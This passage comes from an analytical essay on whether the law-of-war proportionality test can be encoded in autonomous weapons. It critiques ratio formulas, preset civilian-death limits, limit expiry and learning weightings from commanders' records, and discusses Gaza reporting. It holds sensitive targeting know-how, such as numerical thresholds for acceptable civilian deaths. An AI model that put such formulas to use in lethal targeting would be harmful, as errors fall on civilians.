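The formula for choosing between targets follows Article 57(3) of the Protocol, the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a similar advantage. A decision passes if no alternative has the same expected advantage and a better result for civilians. The 2023 paper requires the advantages to be exactly equal, so an attack worth 6.00 and another worth 6.01 would never be compared, even if one killed nobody and the other killed ten. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used "approximately equal", which is closer to the treaty. That wording needs a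 stated tolerance, which can make the grouping of similar targets inconsistent. If a difference of up to 1 counts as similar, 8.2 is similar to both 9 and 7.4, but 9 and 7.4 are not similar to each other. A designer can avoid this by measuring how far each option's advantage falls below the highest one.

The proportionality formula is the ratio test, which in the 2022 version makes a decision legal if harm divided by advantage is at most p. The 2023 version replaces harm with the value for civilians and states the condition as advantage ≤ p × civilian value. This can't be right, because increasing the advantage of an attack would make it harder to justify. Reversing the inequality would not help, because an attack would then become harder to justify as its effect on civilians improved. If the civilian value is inversely proportional to harm, as the paper states, the correct condition is that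 advantage multiplied by civilian value must reach a minimum.

For minimising harm, the 2023 paper does multiply advantage by civilian value, and a decision passes if the product is at least as high as that of every alternative. The 2022 version expresses the same idea as the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Kwik and colleagues justify the ratio on the grounds that the law requires only feasible precautions, so a commander need not accept a large loss of advantage to reduce harm slightly. But a ratio can favour the deadlier attack. A strike with an advantage of 30 that kills six people has a ratio of 0.2, so it would be preferred to the attack on the depot, which kills two and has a ratio of 0.33.

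The model lists the decisions that pass every test, including a check against weapons treaties, in order of military advantage. If the list is empty, then under the model no attack can meet both the commander's goals and the law. Each test has its own module, so a commander could let a drone handle only the task of minimising harm while making the other judgments personally.

### Why the ratio fails at zero

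Applied to the three attacks, with the 2022 ratios, a p of 0.5 and a required advantage of 3, the tests give these results:

| Test | A: train | B: depot | C: radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between similar targets | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportionality | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Minimising harm | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Commander's goal | Pass | Pass | Fail |

No attack passes all four tests. The radar attack has a ratio of zero, the lowest possible, so it rules out the depot attack in the test for minimising harm, but it then fails to achieve the commander's goal. Yet the depot attack is proportionate, achieves the goal and kills fewer people than the only other attack that achieves it.

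The fault arises when expected harm is zero. An attack expected to harm nobody has a harm-to-advantage ratio of zero whether its advantage is 2 or 0.001, so it ranks ahead of every attack expected to harm someone. If the formula divides advantage by harm instead, the result for a harmless attack is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The civilian value in the 2023 paper has the same problem if it is strictly inversely proportional to harm, since it would be infinite when harm is zero.

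A designer could score civilian well-being as a maximum minus the number of deaths and multiply it by military advantage, but the choice of target would then depend on an arbitrary maximum. With a maximum of 10, the train scores 36, the depot 48 and the radar 20, so the depot scores highest. With a maximum of 20, the scores are 126, 108 and 40, so the train scores highest.

The minimum level for advantage fixes the fault if the software applies it before comparing ratios. The radar is then removed, leaving only the train and the depot, and the depot has the lower ratio. Zurek and colleagues include the minimum to rule out attacks that offer too little advantage to be worth carrying out, however harmless they are. But they say the tests can run in parallel, and in that case the radar still eliminates the depot before dropping out itself.

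Even then, a ratio makes sense only if the scale of advantage has a true zero, a point at which there is no advantage. Twenty degrees Celsius, for example, is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. If staff had rated the three attacks on a scale that started ten points higher, the advantages would be 19, 16 and 12. The differences would be the same, and a weighted sum would still rank the attacks in the same order. But the train's ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.32, and the attack on it would pass the proportionality test with p at 0.5. The commander's minimum does not determine the zero point, since it would move from 3 to 13 and exclude the radar as before.

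The obvious zero point for advantage is the situation the attacker would be in after holding fire. That situation still has to be specified, because holding fire might mean losing the target for good or attacking it tomorrow when the station is empty. The advantage can also be negative, for instance if an attack reveals the attacker's position and achieves little else. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports a simulated proportionality assessment in which the computed advantage fell well below zero while the collateral damage stayed high. A plain ratio test would permit such an attack. Four deaths divided by an advantage of −2 gives −2, which is below any positive p. Programmers can prevent this error by requiring H ≤ p × M instead of dividing, and the attack in this example then fails the test.

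### Where does p come from?

Zurek and colleagues call p the "proportionality coefficient" and give no value for it. They suggest that a framework of relevant factors might help researchers infer the weights from many past cases. They see the main difficulty as deciding how much advantage or harm a particular outcome represents. A commander could supply these evaluations, or software could calculate them from a formula or learn them from outcomes that people have scored. The legal tests themselves would be explicit rules that people can inspect.

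This separation is useful for finding errors, but the moral choice is not confined to p, because whoever designs the rating scale also helps to set the limit. If the people who score outcomes double all their ratings of military advantage, every ratio halves and the same p permits twice as many deaths for each target. If a trained model produces the ratings, an inspector can check that the software compared 0.33 with 0.5 correctly and still not know why the model rated the depot at 6.

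With a constant p, the acceptable harm also rises with the advantage without limit. If two deaths are acceptable for an advantage of 6, then 200 are acceptable for an advantage of 600. The ICRC's commentary rejects this, holding that incidental losses should never be extensive. A programmer who followed the commentary would have to cap incidental losses as well as set the ratio.

The law has worked without a number because it allows for a range of reasonable judgments. Zurek and colleagues imagine the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. Equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack. A commander who did attack would need to show what advantage and harm they expected and that their judgment was not unreasonable, but would not have to state how much weight they gave to each additional injured civilian. The software,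 however, has to use one value of p on every mission, and the range of reasonable judgments does not indicate which value to choose.

### The case for calculating

Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, argues that people should choose the numbers openly and let the machine calculate. Winter, a lawyer at Newcastle University, expects machines to remain unable to make moral judgments for decades, and so to apply only judgments people have already made. He sees proportionality as a utilitarian principle because it compares the gain from an attack with the harm. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up all the pleasure and pain an action causes for everyone affected, and approving the action if the pleasure is greater. Winter would use this method, but replace pleasure with military gain and pain with civilian harm.

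To address the lack of a common scale, Winter draws on the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May, who recommend expressing the value of a target in lives saved whenever feasible. Both sides of the balance are then in the same unit. To compare a death with a dozen serious injuries, he uses Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure or pain greater, which includes its intensity, duration and certainty and the number of people it affects. People would assign the values before the weapon is deployed. Winter points out that governments already put a figure on life. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.6 million.

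Parts of this argument are strong. Officials, lawyers, ethicists and officers can discuss a weighting calmly in advance, while a soldier under fire must decide quickly and may be afraid. If states publish the numbers, other people can criticise them. States could even agree to give civilian harm more weight than the law now requires, which Winter thinks may be more achievable than a ban on autonomous weapons. He also insists that advantage and harm be counted consistently. Many states count the advantage of a whole operation, and he would accept this only if they also count its overall harm, including long-term effects on health. A score that included a month of gains but only one afternoon of deaths would be biased.

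The claim that proportionality is itself a utilitarian principle is weaker. Bentham's calculation includes everyone affected, but the legal rule leaves out the deaths of enemy soldiers, which can contribute to the military advantage. Winter also describes the rule as a ban on harm that exceeds the gain, but the treaty bans harm that is "excessive" in relation to the gain and does not set the limit at the point where the two are equal. If both are measured in lives, Winter's version would permit an attack that saves 100 soldiers and kills 99 civilians, and forbid one that saves six soldiers and kills seven civilians.

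Counting lives saved works best in cases like that of Solis's captain, whose wounded men would die without evacuation. It is much harder for the bridge whose destruction delays an armoured column by two days. Somebody would have to forecast the next weeks of fighting with and without the delay, and the number of lives saved could be anything from zero to thousands. Armies also fight for things other than lives, such as territory or independence, and if only lives counted, surrender might often have the best score. The Department of Transportation's figure is also meant for a different purpose, which is to help officials decide how much to spend on reducing risks to the public. In an attack, one side gains the advantage and civilians on the other side die for it. Winter himself notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency denies that its similar figure is the value of an individual life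 and wants to move away from the concept.

### Does incommensurability rule out encoding?

Critics reply that no calculation can capture the judgment, because military advantage and civilian lives cannot be measured on a common scale. Winter quotes Michael Walzer, who found "no ready way" to establish a stable view of the values against which to measure the destruction of war. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that AI targeting tools may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises work by the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who concludes that current systems cannot make the qualitative, context-dependent judgments that the rule requires.

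Philosophers have a test for incommensurability that makes the objection more precise. Suppose a commander has thought carefully about the bridge and can't say whether a two-day delay justifies four deaths. If the delay and the deaths were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one side would decide the question, so a delay of two days and one hour should clearly justify the attack. Most people would still be undecided. This suggests that the two sides weren't equal on a common scale. Another explanation is that an exact rate exists and the commander doesn't know it. Either way, a programmer who enters w = 1.37 can't claim to have found the correct rate.

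This is a serious problem for a weighted sum, because the formula applies its exact rate to every choice, including those that leave careful people undecided. The programmer could defend the rate as a convention, like a speed limit, but would then have to give up the claim that the score measures which attack is really better.

A cap requires much less. To set a limit of three deaths for a fuel depot, a commander needs to judge only that more than three would be too many for that target, without setting a general rate or comparing depots with bridges. The exact limit is still somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can explain why three deaths are acceptable and four are not. But the commander can set the cap low enough that every attack it permits is clearly proportionate. It will then block some borderline attacks that are lawful, and its errors will favour civilians as long as the estimates of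 harm are sound.

The objection is even weaker against a rough ranking of clear cases. Winter reports that the military lawyer Michael Schmitt expects broad agreement on such cases. A programmer can separate them from the disputed ones by using a range of weightings instead of one. Suppose reasonable people would accept any w between 0.5 and 2.5. The software calculates each score at both ends of the range. The depot scores 5 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 2.5, and the radar scores 2 at both, so both attacks are acceptable at every reasonable weighting. The train scores 6 at w = 0.5 and −6 at w = 2.5, so reasonable people would disagree about it, and the weapon should not attack it without a human decision. The calculation does not settle the choice between the depot and the radar, because the depot scores higher at w = 0.5 and the radar scores higher at w = 2.5.

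An attack that passes at the strictest weighting in the range passes at all the others, so the rule becomes M ≥ 2.5 × H, a ratio test with p = 0.4. The arithmetic is the same as before, but 2.5 is now a safety margin, chosen so that attacks in the disputed range fail. People can agree on a margin without agreeing on what a life is worth in days of delay, although they may still dispute how wide the range should be.

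For a weapon that must act without consulting an operator, the most defensible arrangement uses the forms in a fixed order. The software first removes attacks that fall short of the commander's minimum advantage, then those that exceed either a strict ratio or an absolute cap on deaths. It treats the remaining attacks whose advantage is close to the highest as equal and selects the least harmful of them. With a minimum advantage of 3, a p of 0.4 and a cap of three deaths, the software rejects the radar because its advantage is too low and the train because the harm is too great, which leaves the depot. If a smaller bomb could achieve an advantage of 5.8 at the depot and kill nobody, the software would select it in the last step.

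## Can a commander set the acceptable civilian harm before the weapon is launched?

With a preset limit, a commander and staff set the cap on civilian deaths before launch. They judge how much the target matters and how much harm they would accept to destroy it, so the weapon only has to estimate the harm and compare it with the limit.

### Where the proposal came from

Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College, proposed in *No One at the Controls* (2012) that the commander set the greatest collateral damage allowed on a specific mission. If the robot's estimate exceeded that limit, it would need a human's approval to attack. Thurnher thought it unclear whether a robot's own decision about what harm is excessive could meet the standard of the reasonable commander, so he left that decision to the commander.

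Critics argued that a robot can't weigh harm against advantage "holistically". Thurnher replied that the commander's orders about acceptable damage may already contain that judgment, and that the law does not require the judgment to be holistic.

A robot needs a radio link to ask for approval to exceed its limit. Thurnher wanted the person who answers to clearly understand what the robot is facing, because otherwise they would merely rubber-stamp its requests. But he also valued these robots because they can strike after an enemy has cut their communications. Nobody can then approve an exception, so the limit becomes a hard constraint.

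A year later, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, applied the idea to types of target. A weapon could have a preset limit of X civilian deaths for attacking a tank, provided a human had already judged X to be generally proportionate. They did not think X had to be exact, since the ICRC's commentary leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". The harder problem is that the military advantage of destroying a target changes with the situation. For example, five civilian deaths may be acceptable for destroying a headquarters early in a war, but not when the enemy is close to defeat.

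Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a limit must either be very conservative or be adjustable. For a fixed limit, they suggest that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If destroying a tank would not justify even one death, the commander should not use a weapon with that limit. Staff could set an adjustable limit just before launch and change it by radio during the mission. They also expect that software will eventually adjust the limit itself, for example by raising it when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks.

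That last step gives the sensors a larger role. Suppose the rule allows one civilian death per tank, or two per tank in a group of five or more. People still wrote the rule, but if the weapon finds four tanks and misidentifies a tractor as a fifth, the rule lets it kill twice as many civilians per tank. The rule also allows ten deaths for a group of five, and a commander who accepts two deaths for one tank has not necessarily accepted ten for five. A second limit, on total civilian deaths in the mission, would deal with this.

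### Three ways to judge in advance

Zając starts from the view that no foreseeable software can decide what civilian harm is excessive. He asks whether people can make that decision for the weapon ahead of time, and offers three solutions.

The first is to use autonomous weapons only where they will not harm civilians. A proportionality judgment is necessary only if civilians or their property are close enough to suffer harm and precautions can't remove the danger. Zając thinks no such judgment is needed for most targets at sea, almost all targets in the air, and targets on land in some deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which no civilians would be present. Zając would ignore trivial damage, such as a pothole in a country road, because otherwise almost any attack on land would break the rule.

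Lawyers disagree about how useful such weapons would be. Wagner concluded in *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012) that the law would permit autonomous weapons "only in the rarest of circumstances", which would make them useless. Replying to a similar claim by Amoroso, Zając points out that military planners are most interested in controlling the air and sea, where civilians are usually absent. The same fighter jet could also fly autonomously in empty airspace and carry a pilot for complex ground attacks. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, which supports Zając's argument.

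But a commander who expects an area to be free of civilians is also making a forecast. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the case as an example of human error, but it also shows that civilians can fly over a sea battle. Schmitt and Thurnher note that few areas are always free of civilians, so a weapon that can't recognise civilians arguably needs a time limit as well as a boundary.

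The second solution covers strikes on a specific target that people have identified, such as a bridge or headquarters. Senior officers often make the proportionality judgment already, because they know the wider plan and the pilot may not. They then give the pilot a target and a limit on collateral damage. Zając sees no moral difference between a pilot who follows these conditions and a machine that does. He even sees an advantage in the machine, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may unconsciously lower the harm estimate to fit the limit.

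Zając says a judgment of this kind has an "expiry date". A rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. He would give the weapon about as long as a pilot usually has to carry out such a strike, typically hours and perhaps a day.

The third solution, the "price tag", is the most ambitious, because commanders set the limit before anyone has found the target. A weapon searches one sector of the front for tanks, artillery or air-defence vehicles. Every few days, commanders decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a tank in that sector. The argument for this depends on what the lawyer William Boothby calls generic military advantage. Destroying a tank weakens the enemy's army almost wherever the tank is. A particular tank may also have tactical importance, but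 the weapon can't detect this, so the commander counts that importance as zero. The limit would then underestimate the advantage of many strikes, and the weapon would be more restrained than a soldier who could see the whole situation.

A preset limit on civilian deaths works only if commanders base it on the least important tank in the sector. Suppose there are ten tanks. The staff would accept five civilian deaths for each of the three that block a road, but only one for each of the seven in reserve. The average is 2.2. If the staff rounded this down to two, the limit would be too high for the seven tanks in reserve. A limit of one would be acceptable for all ten, but the weapon could not attack the three important tanks whenever two or more civilians were likely to die. Zając writes of both a "generic" tank and a tank's minimal value, but only the minimal value supports his claim that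 the weapon would err on the side of restraint.

Even the minimal value can fall to zero. Zając makes an exception for an enemy who is about to surrender, since destroying their tanks achieves nothing. He also expects weapons to attack some abandoned or broken-down tanks by mistake, and wants commanders to allow for this. If a third of the tanks in a sector were worthless wrecks that the weapon couldn't tell from working tanks, the average strike would bring only two-thirds of the advantage of destroying a working tank. Commanders would need to lower the limit on civilian harm or keep the weapon out of the sector.

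### Objections to the price tag

In a 2014 article, Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war or the battle, but not if it means an hour or a few hours before the attack. Otherwise, he argues, artillery and torpedoes would be impossible to use, since they also take time to reach their targets. The comparison shows that some delay is acceptable, but it does little to justify relying on a preset value that may be several days old, because a shell or torpedo usually arrives within minutes.

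The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając accepts this for a precise figure such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive in nearly all circumstances, and that killing one is usually not. This is a good defence of a limit of one, the figure Schmitt and Thurnher also suggest, but it gives little support to a limit of ten, which lies in the range where reasonable people disagree.

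Amoroso fears that price tags would reduce proportionality to counting. He thinks a careful assessment also considers which civilians and objects an attack would harm and what the indirect effects would be. For example, he gives children's lives more weight than other civilians' lives. Zając rejects this ranking because it could encourage soldiers to treat some groups of civilians as acceptable targets. He relies on his proposed database of essential infrastructure to account for indirect effects, and notes that pilots also depend on staff for this information. The software would need separate rules for such sites, because a limit of two deaths doesn't indicate how much damage to a water supply is acceptable.

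Zając responds to the complaint that following a formula is inhuman by arguing that medicine relies on formulas too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, few people would have wanted local doctors to distribute vaccines by intuition instead of following specialists' priorities. He adds that every war involves tens of thousands of similar decisions about tanks and supply trucks, and that soldiers already treat them alike. The medical comparison is a good argument for consistency. But health authorities can publish their priorities and let the public challenge them, while an army would have reason to keep its limits on civilian harm secret from an enemy who could exploit them.

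### A limit that is six hours old

A limit that is sound at launch can be wrong by the time the weapon strikes. Suppose that at 06:00 an enemy tank is blocking the main road that a brigade needs for an offensive. The staff decide that clearing the road would justify up to two civilian deaths, and they launch a weapon that can stay in the air for eight hours. Low cloud hides the tank. At 10:00 the commander moves the offensive to another road. At noon the cloud clears, and the weapon identifies the tank, estimates that a strike would kill two people in a nearby house, and fires because that is within the limit.

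| Input | At 06:00 | At noon | Could the weapon detect the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Enemy tank on the road | Same tank, same place | No change to detect |
| Military advantage | Opens the road for the offensive | Enemy has one tank fewer | No |
| Acceptable harm | Two deaths | One death, if the staff judged again | No |
| Expected deaths | None, because the house is empty | Two | Yes, with good enough sensors |
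| Urgency | Brigade needs the road that day | None | No |

The weapon has identified the target, estimated the harm and applied the limit correctly, but the military advantage has changed, and so has the number of deaths it can justify. The attack is also no longer urgent. Waiting for people to leave the house could have delayed the offensive at 06:00, but at noon it would have almost no disadvantage. The duty to take feasible precautions therefore probably requires the attacker to wait, even if two deaths were still proportionate.

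The launch may have been lawful, given what the staff knew at 06:00. But they have a duty to cancel an attack that becomes disproportionate, and they have known about the new plan since 10:00. If they could reach the weapon and forgot to, they are at fault. If they could not, Zając would compare the weapon to a pilot or a submarine crew who are out of contact and act on obsolete orders. But a pilot over the road might notice that no brigade was coming. The staff also chose to send a weapon with eight hours of endurance, knowing that plans change.

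An expiry time would have prevented this strike without any radio contact. If the limit had lapsed after two hours, the weapon could not have used it at noon. The expiry time is hard to choose because it depends on how often plans change, which the staff would have to guess in a real battle. If plans in this sector change at random, on average once every twelve hours, the chance that the plan has changed after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/12), which is 8% after one hour, 15% after two and 39% after six. The staff can then choose a time based on the risk they will accept. After three days the chance is over 99%, so a limit that lasts for days must not depend on the current plan. Schmitt and Thurnher note that US policy already requires measures to ensure that an autonomous weapon finishes within the time its commander intended, and otherwise stops or seeks further human input.

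Radio updates are more precise, because staff can raise or lower the limit as soon as the plan changes. Thurnher wanted commanders to send revised orders quickly and to be able to recall any weapon that can't receive them in flight. He expected the most trouble with underwater systems, which may have no regular contact with headquarters. Somebody must also track which weapons still carry limits based on the old plan. The designer has to decide what happens when no message arrives. If the weapon keeps its last limit, an enemy can keep an outdated limit in force by jamming the radio. If the limit lapses unless staff renew it every half hour, jamming stops the weapon from firing, which protects civilians but gives the enemy a way to disable the weapon.

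Restricting the weapon to a narrower area would stop it from applying a limit meant for this tank to less important tanks elsewhere, and would keep it away from places where the staff expected more civilians. It would not have helped here, because the tank had not moved.

With a lower limit of one death, the weapon would have held its fire at noon without needing a clock or a radio. A limit of zero would nearly remove the problem, because a strike expected to harm no civilians has no civilian deaths for its military advantage to outweigh. But if the cloud had cleared at 07:00 with two people in the house, either limit would have made the weapon leave the road blocked, even though the staff had judged two deaths acceptable.

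These remedies work best together. The staff could set a permanent limit of one civilian death, low enough to be acceptable when attacking any working tank in the sector, whatever the plan, and a temporary limit of two that lapses at 08:00 unless they renew it by radio. The weapon could clear the road early in the morning, and by noon it would be back to the limit of one and would hold its fire. If the enemy began to surrender, even one death would be too many, and the staff would have to recall the weapon.

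### Numerical limits in practice

Armed forces already use numerical limits on expected civilian deaths, but people apply them with the help of software. In the US procedure that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, staff estimate likely casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Casualty cut-offs determine who must approve the attack, with greater likely harm requiring a more senior officer. An estimate below a cut-off does not make the attack proportionate, and the approving commander must still weigh the harm against the military advantage.

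The most detailed reports of numerical limits concern Israel's air campaign in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times report by Kingsley and colleagues (2024), described four levels of risk in Israeli military protocols, which allowed no civilian deaths in a strike, or up to five, ten or twenty. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an order allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to twenty civilians in each strike. From November, the military halved this limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than a hundred civilians.

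The magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call had published similar claims in April 2024 about Lavender, which Fortune (2024) described as an AI-based system for identifying people to kill. Two of the magazine's sources said the army had permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked, according to text that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Guardian's account, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries, refers to "pre-authorised limits" that changed over time and with the target's seniority.

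The Israeli military (IDF) disputed these reports. A spokesman quoted by The Washington Times (2024) wrote that no Hamas member was "automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties", and that the military had targeted nobody in a strike expected to cause a hundred civilian casualties. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its procedures require an individual assessment of advantage and harm for every target. In a separate statement on its data tools, it said its rules do not let technology identify targets in place of people, and that an operational commander decides on each attack. The IDF later acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

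The two sides contradict each other about the strikes expected to endanger a hundred civilians, but they may not about the limit of twenty, because an officer authorised to risk twenty lives could still have to assess each strike individually. The Times interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials and checked the orders with officers who knew them, so its account is stronger than one based on two unnamed sources. Still, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence institute, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify such claims without access to the systems.

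None of these reports describes limits inside an autonomous weapon, where a limit would work differently. An officer with authority to risk twenty civilians can still refuse to kill three to hit a lookout. An autonomous weapon with the same limit, and no other test of proportionality, would attack the lookout whenever it estimated twenty or fewer civilian deaths. According to Kingsley, the standard limit of twenty applied to targets as different as rocket factories and the lowest-ranking fighters. A machine with only that limit would therefore allow as many civilian deaths for one of the lowest-ranking fighters as for a rocket factory.

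The Gaza reports also show why a limit on each strike does not control the total. An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, which 25 strikes at the limit of twenty would reach. Military officials told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, whom the newspaper consulted, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The military removed it two days after the order. A group of autonomous weapons would also need a cumulative limit. Either the weapons would have to stay in contact to share a running count, or the total would have to be divided between them before launch.

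Outdated information has also caused deaths in practice. Kingsley reported that in mid-November 2023 the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer linked to the militant group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. An autonomous weapon that could recognise him and look for him just before firing might have avoided that mistake. The same check would not have helped with the tank, which was where the staff had said it would be.

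## Can a machine learn the weighting from commanders' past decisions?

A preset limit works only if someone can state the limit as a number. Zurek and colleagues doubt that commanders could say how much weight they gave each extra enemy officer killed or waiter injured, although all of them would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. They suggest inferring these weights from many cases, which assumes that commanders' decisions reflect a weighting they can't state.

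### Copying decisions and inferring objectives

The simpler method, imitation learning, copies the decisions. Programmers collect past cases, each with a description of the target, the expected harm and the commander's answer, and train a model to predict the answer. For a single type of target, they could use this formula:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(L − H)))

H is the expected number of civilian deaths, L is the commander's limit, and k sets how sharply approval falls around that limit. With L = 4.5 and k = 2, the commander approves 73% of strikes expected to kill four civilians and 27% of those expected to kill five. During training, the software searches for the L and k that make the recorded answers most probable.

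The other method infers the objective behind the decisions. When it covers sequences of actions, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Programmers assume that the commander is more likely to approve a strike with a higher score, M − w × H, and the software looks for the weighting w that best explains the decisions. Suppose a commander approved the attack on the fuel depot (advantage 6, two deaths) and refused the attack on the ammunition train (advantage 9, six deaths). If the commander always approves strikes that score zero or more and refuses the rest, the approval means w is no more than 3, and the refusal means it is above 1.5. More decisions would narrow the range.

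An inferred weighting can be applied to any target with an advantage rating, even a type missing from the records, whereas a limit copied from decisions about depots can't be applied to bridges. But the weighting works for new types of target only if the commander trades harm against advantage at a constant rate.

### Two commanders and one model

Suppose one commander accepts up to two expected civilian deaths for a certain type of target and another accepts up to ten. Each judges fourteen strikes, with expected deaths from zero to thirteen. Both approve the strikes with up to two deaths and refuse those with eleven or more, but they disagree on every strike with three to ten.

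If programmers pool the 28 answers and fit the formula, they get a limit of 6.5, so a weapon that fires when approval is more likely than not will accept up to six deaths. Neither commander holds that limit. The strict one would call a strike that kills six civilians excessive, and the lenient one would still attack at seven. The fitted curve also hides their disagreement, because it gives a 79% chance of approval at three deaths and 21% at ten, although half of the answers were approvals in both cases.

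The result also depends on which commander made the most decisions. If the lenient commander had supplied three-quarters of the records, a model that followed the majority would accept ten deaths. A busy headquarters would therefore have more influence on the limit than a quiet one, even if its judgment was worse. Recording who made each decision would let the model learn a limit for each commander, but somebody would then have to choose between them.

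### Approved strikes alone cannot show the limit

Suppose the records contain only five approved strikes, with expected deaths of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. A commander with a limit of four would have approved all of them, and so would one with a limit of ten or a hundred. Raising the limit, L, always makes approvals more probable under the formula, so the software would keep raising it and never reach a best value. A programmer might instead set the limit at four, the highest approved figure, but the commander's actual limit may be higher if no target with more civilians nearby came up.

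A refusal at five deaths would show that the limit lies between four and five. But refusals are hard to collect because planners who expect one often choose a smaller bomb or wait for night before asking for approval, so the commander sees only the revised plan.

Rules about who may approve a strike can distort the records too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by the lawyer Gregory McNeal showing that, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US strikes with an expected civilian toll of 30 needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The strikes that a field headquarters approved itself would therefore all have expected tolls below 30, whatever its commanders thought excessive. A model trained on those records could learn the limit of a commander's authority as if it were the limit of proportionality.

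### Different objectives, same decisions

Even complete records may fit several objectives. The decisions to attack the depot on the edge of town and spare the train in the station are consistent with a cap of three deaths, a weighting of 2, or a rule against attacks in town centres. These objectives give different answers for two further targets outside the town, a bridge and a lookout post:

| Objective | Train (M = 9, H = 6) | Depot (M = 6, H = 2) | Bridge (M = 10, H = 4) | Lookout post (M = 1, H = 1) |
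|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of three deaths | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Weighting of 2 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| No attacks in town centres | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |

A programmer who saw only the first two decisions could not tell which objective the commander held, and a weapon with the wrong objective might kill a civilian to destroy a lookout post.

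The ambiguity is worse if nobody recorded the military advantage. A commander who accepts ten deaths to destroy a headquarters may value the headquarters at 20 and use a weighting of 2, or value it at 10 and use a weighting of 1. The limit, M / w, is ten in both cases. But for a bridge rated at 6, the first weighting allows three deaths and the second allows six. Nobody can tell from the records whether the commander thought the headquarters very important or gave civilian lives little weight.

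### Problems with real records

Most strikes in open country involve no expected civilian deaths, so they provide almost no information about the limit. Borderline cases are the informative ones, and programmers would need enough of them for each type of target and kind of war. Armies also keep much of this material secret. McNeal had to reconstruct the US thresholds from leaked documents and testimony. An army could train a model on its own classified records, but outsiders could not check what the model had learned.

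Records also tend to leave out the reasons for a decision. Zając notes that soldiers in combat seldom know how destroying a particular target will affect the wider campaign. He imagines three soldiers who each destroy a tank. One fears the tank will kill him, another thinks his side will win if it destroys more tanks than it loses, and the third thinks destroying an expensive tank is worth the cost of a cheap missile. A model trained on their decisions would receive the same example three times. Only the first soldier's reason depends on an immediate threat, so only he might have held fire if the tank had been abandoned.

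The recorded harm may be missing or wrong. Suppose staff regularly forecast two deaths for strikes on apartment buildings that in fact kill six people, and nobody searches the rubble afterwards. The model learns that commanders accept two deaths, and if the weapon uses the same faulty forecasts, it will repeat the error. If programmers replaced the forecasts with true death tolls, the model would wrongly learn that commanders knowingly accepted six deaths. Programmers need the figure the commander saw to train the model, and the true toll to correct the forecasting software.

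Some of the commanders' past decisions will be bad ones. If the New York Times's account of the Gaza campaign is right, the number of civilians whom officers could endanger to strike a low-ranking fighter fell from twenty to ten within weeks. A model trained on October's strikes would therefore be more permissive than one trained on December's, even though the law had not changed. Programmers could remove unlawful strikes from the training data, but courts have ruled on very few, so someone would have to make the judgments about the rest that the model was supposed to make.

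A weapon may also be used in a different kind of war from the one it was trained on. Under Wright's matrix, commanders refrain from some proportionate attacks in counter-insurgency. A weapon trained on their decisions would hold fire against an invading army in cases where the law allows an attack. One trained on a war between large armies could attack in a counter-insurgency where commanders would refrain. The formula gives a probability for any input, however unlike the training cases, so a high probability doesn't show that the training data included similar cases.

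### Hypothetical cases and expert panels

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by inventing the cases. They can give every participant the same facts, change one fact at a time, record refusals as well as approvals, and ask for reasons. They can also include strikes that no lawful commander would order.

Experiments suggest that the disagreement between commanders is real and not just a product of poor records. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested legal and moral experts, military officers and lay people. The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the lay people, responded well to the relevant facts. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. According to *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, 289 academics from 11 countries,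 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens answered questions about acceptable civilian casualties in two scenarios.

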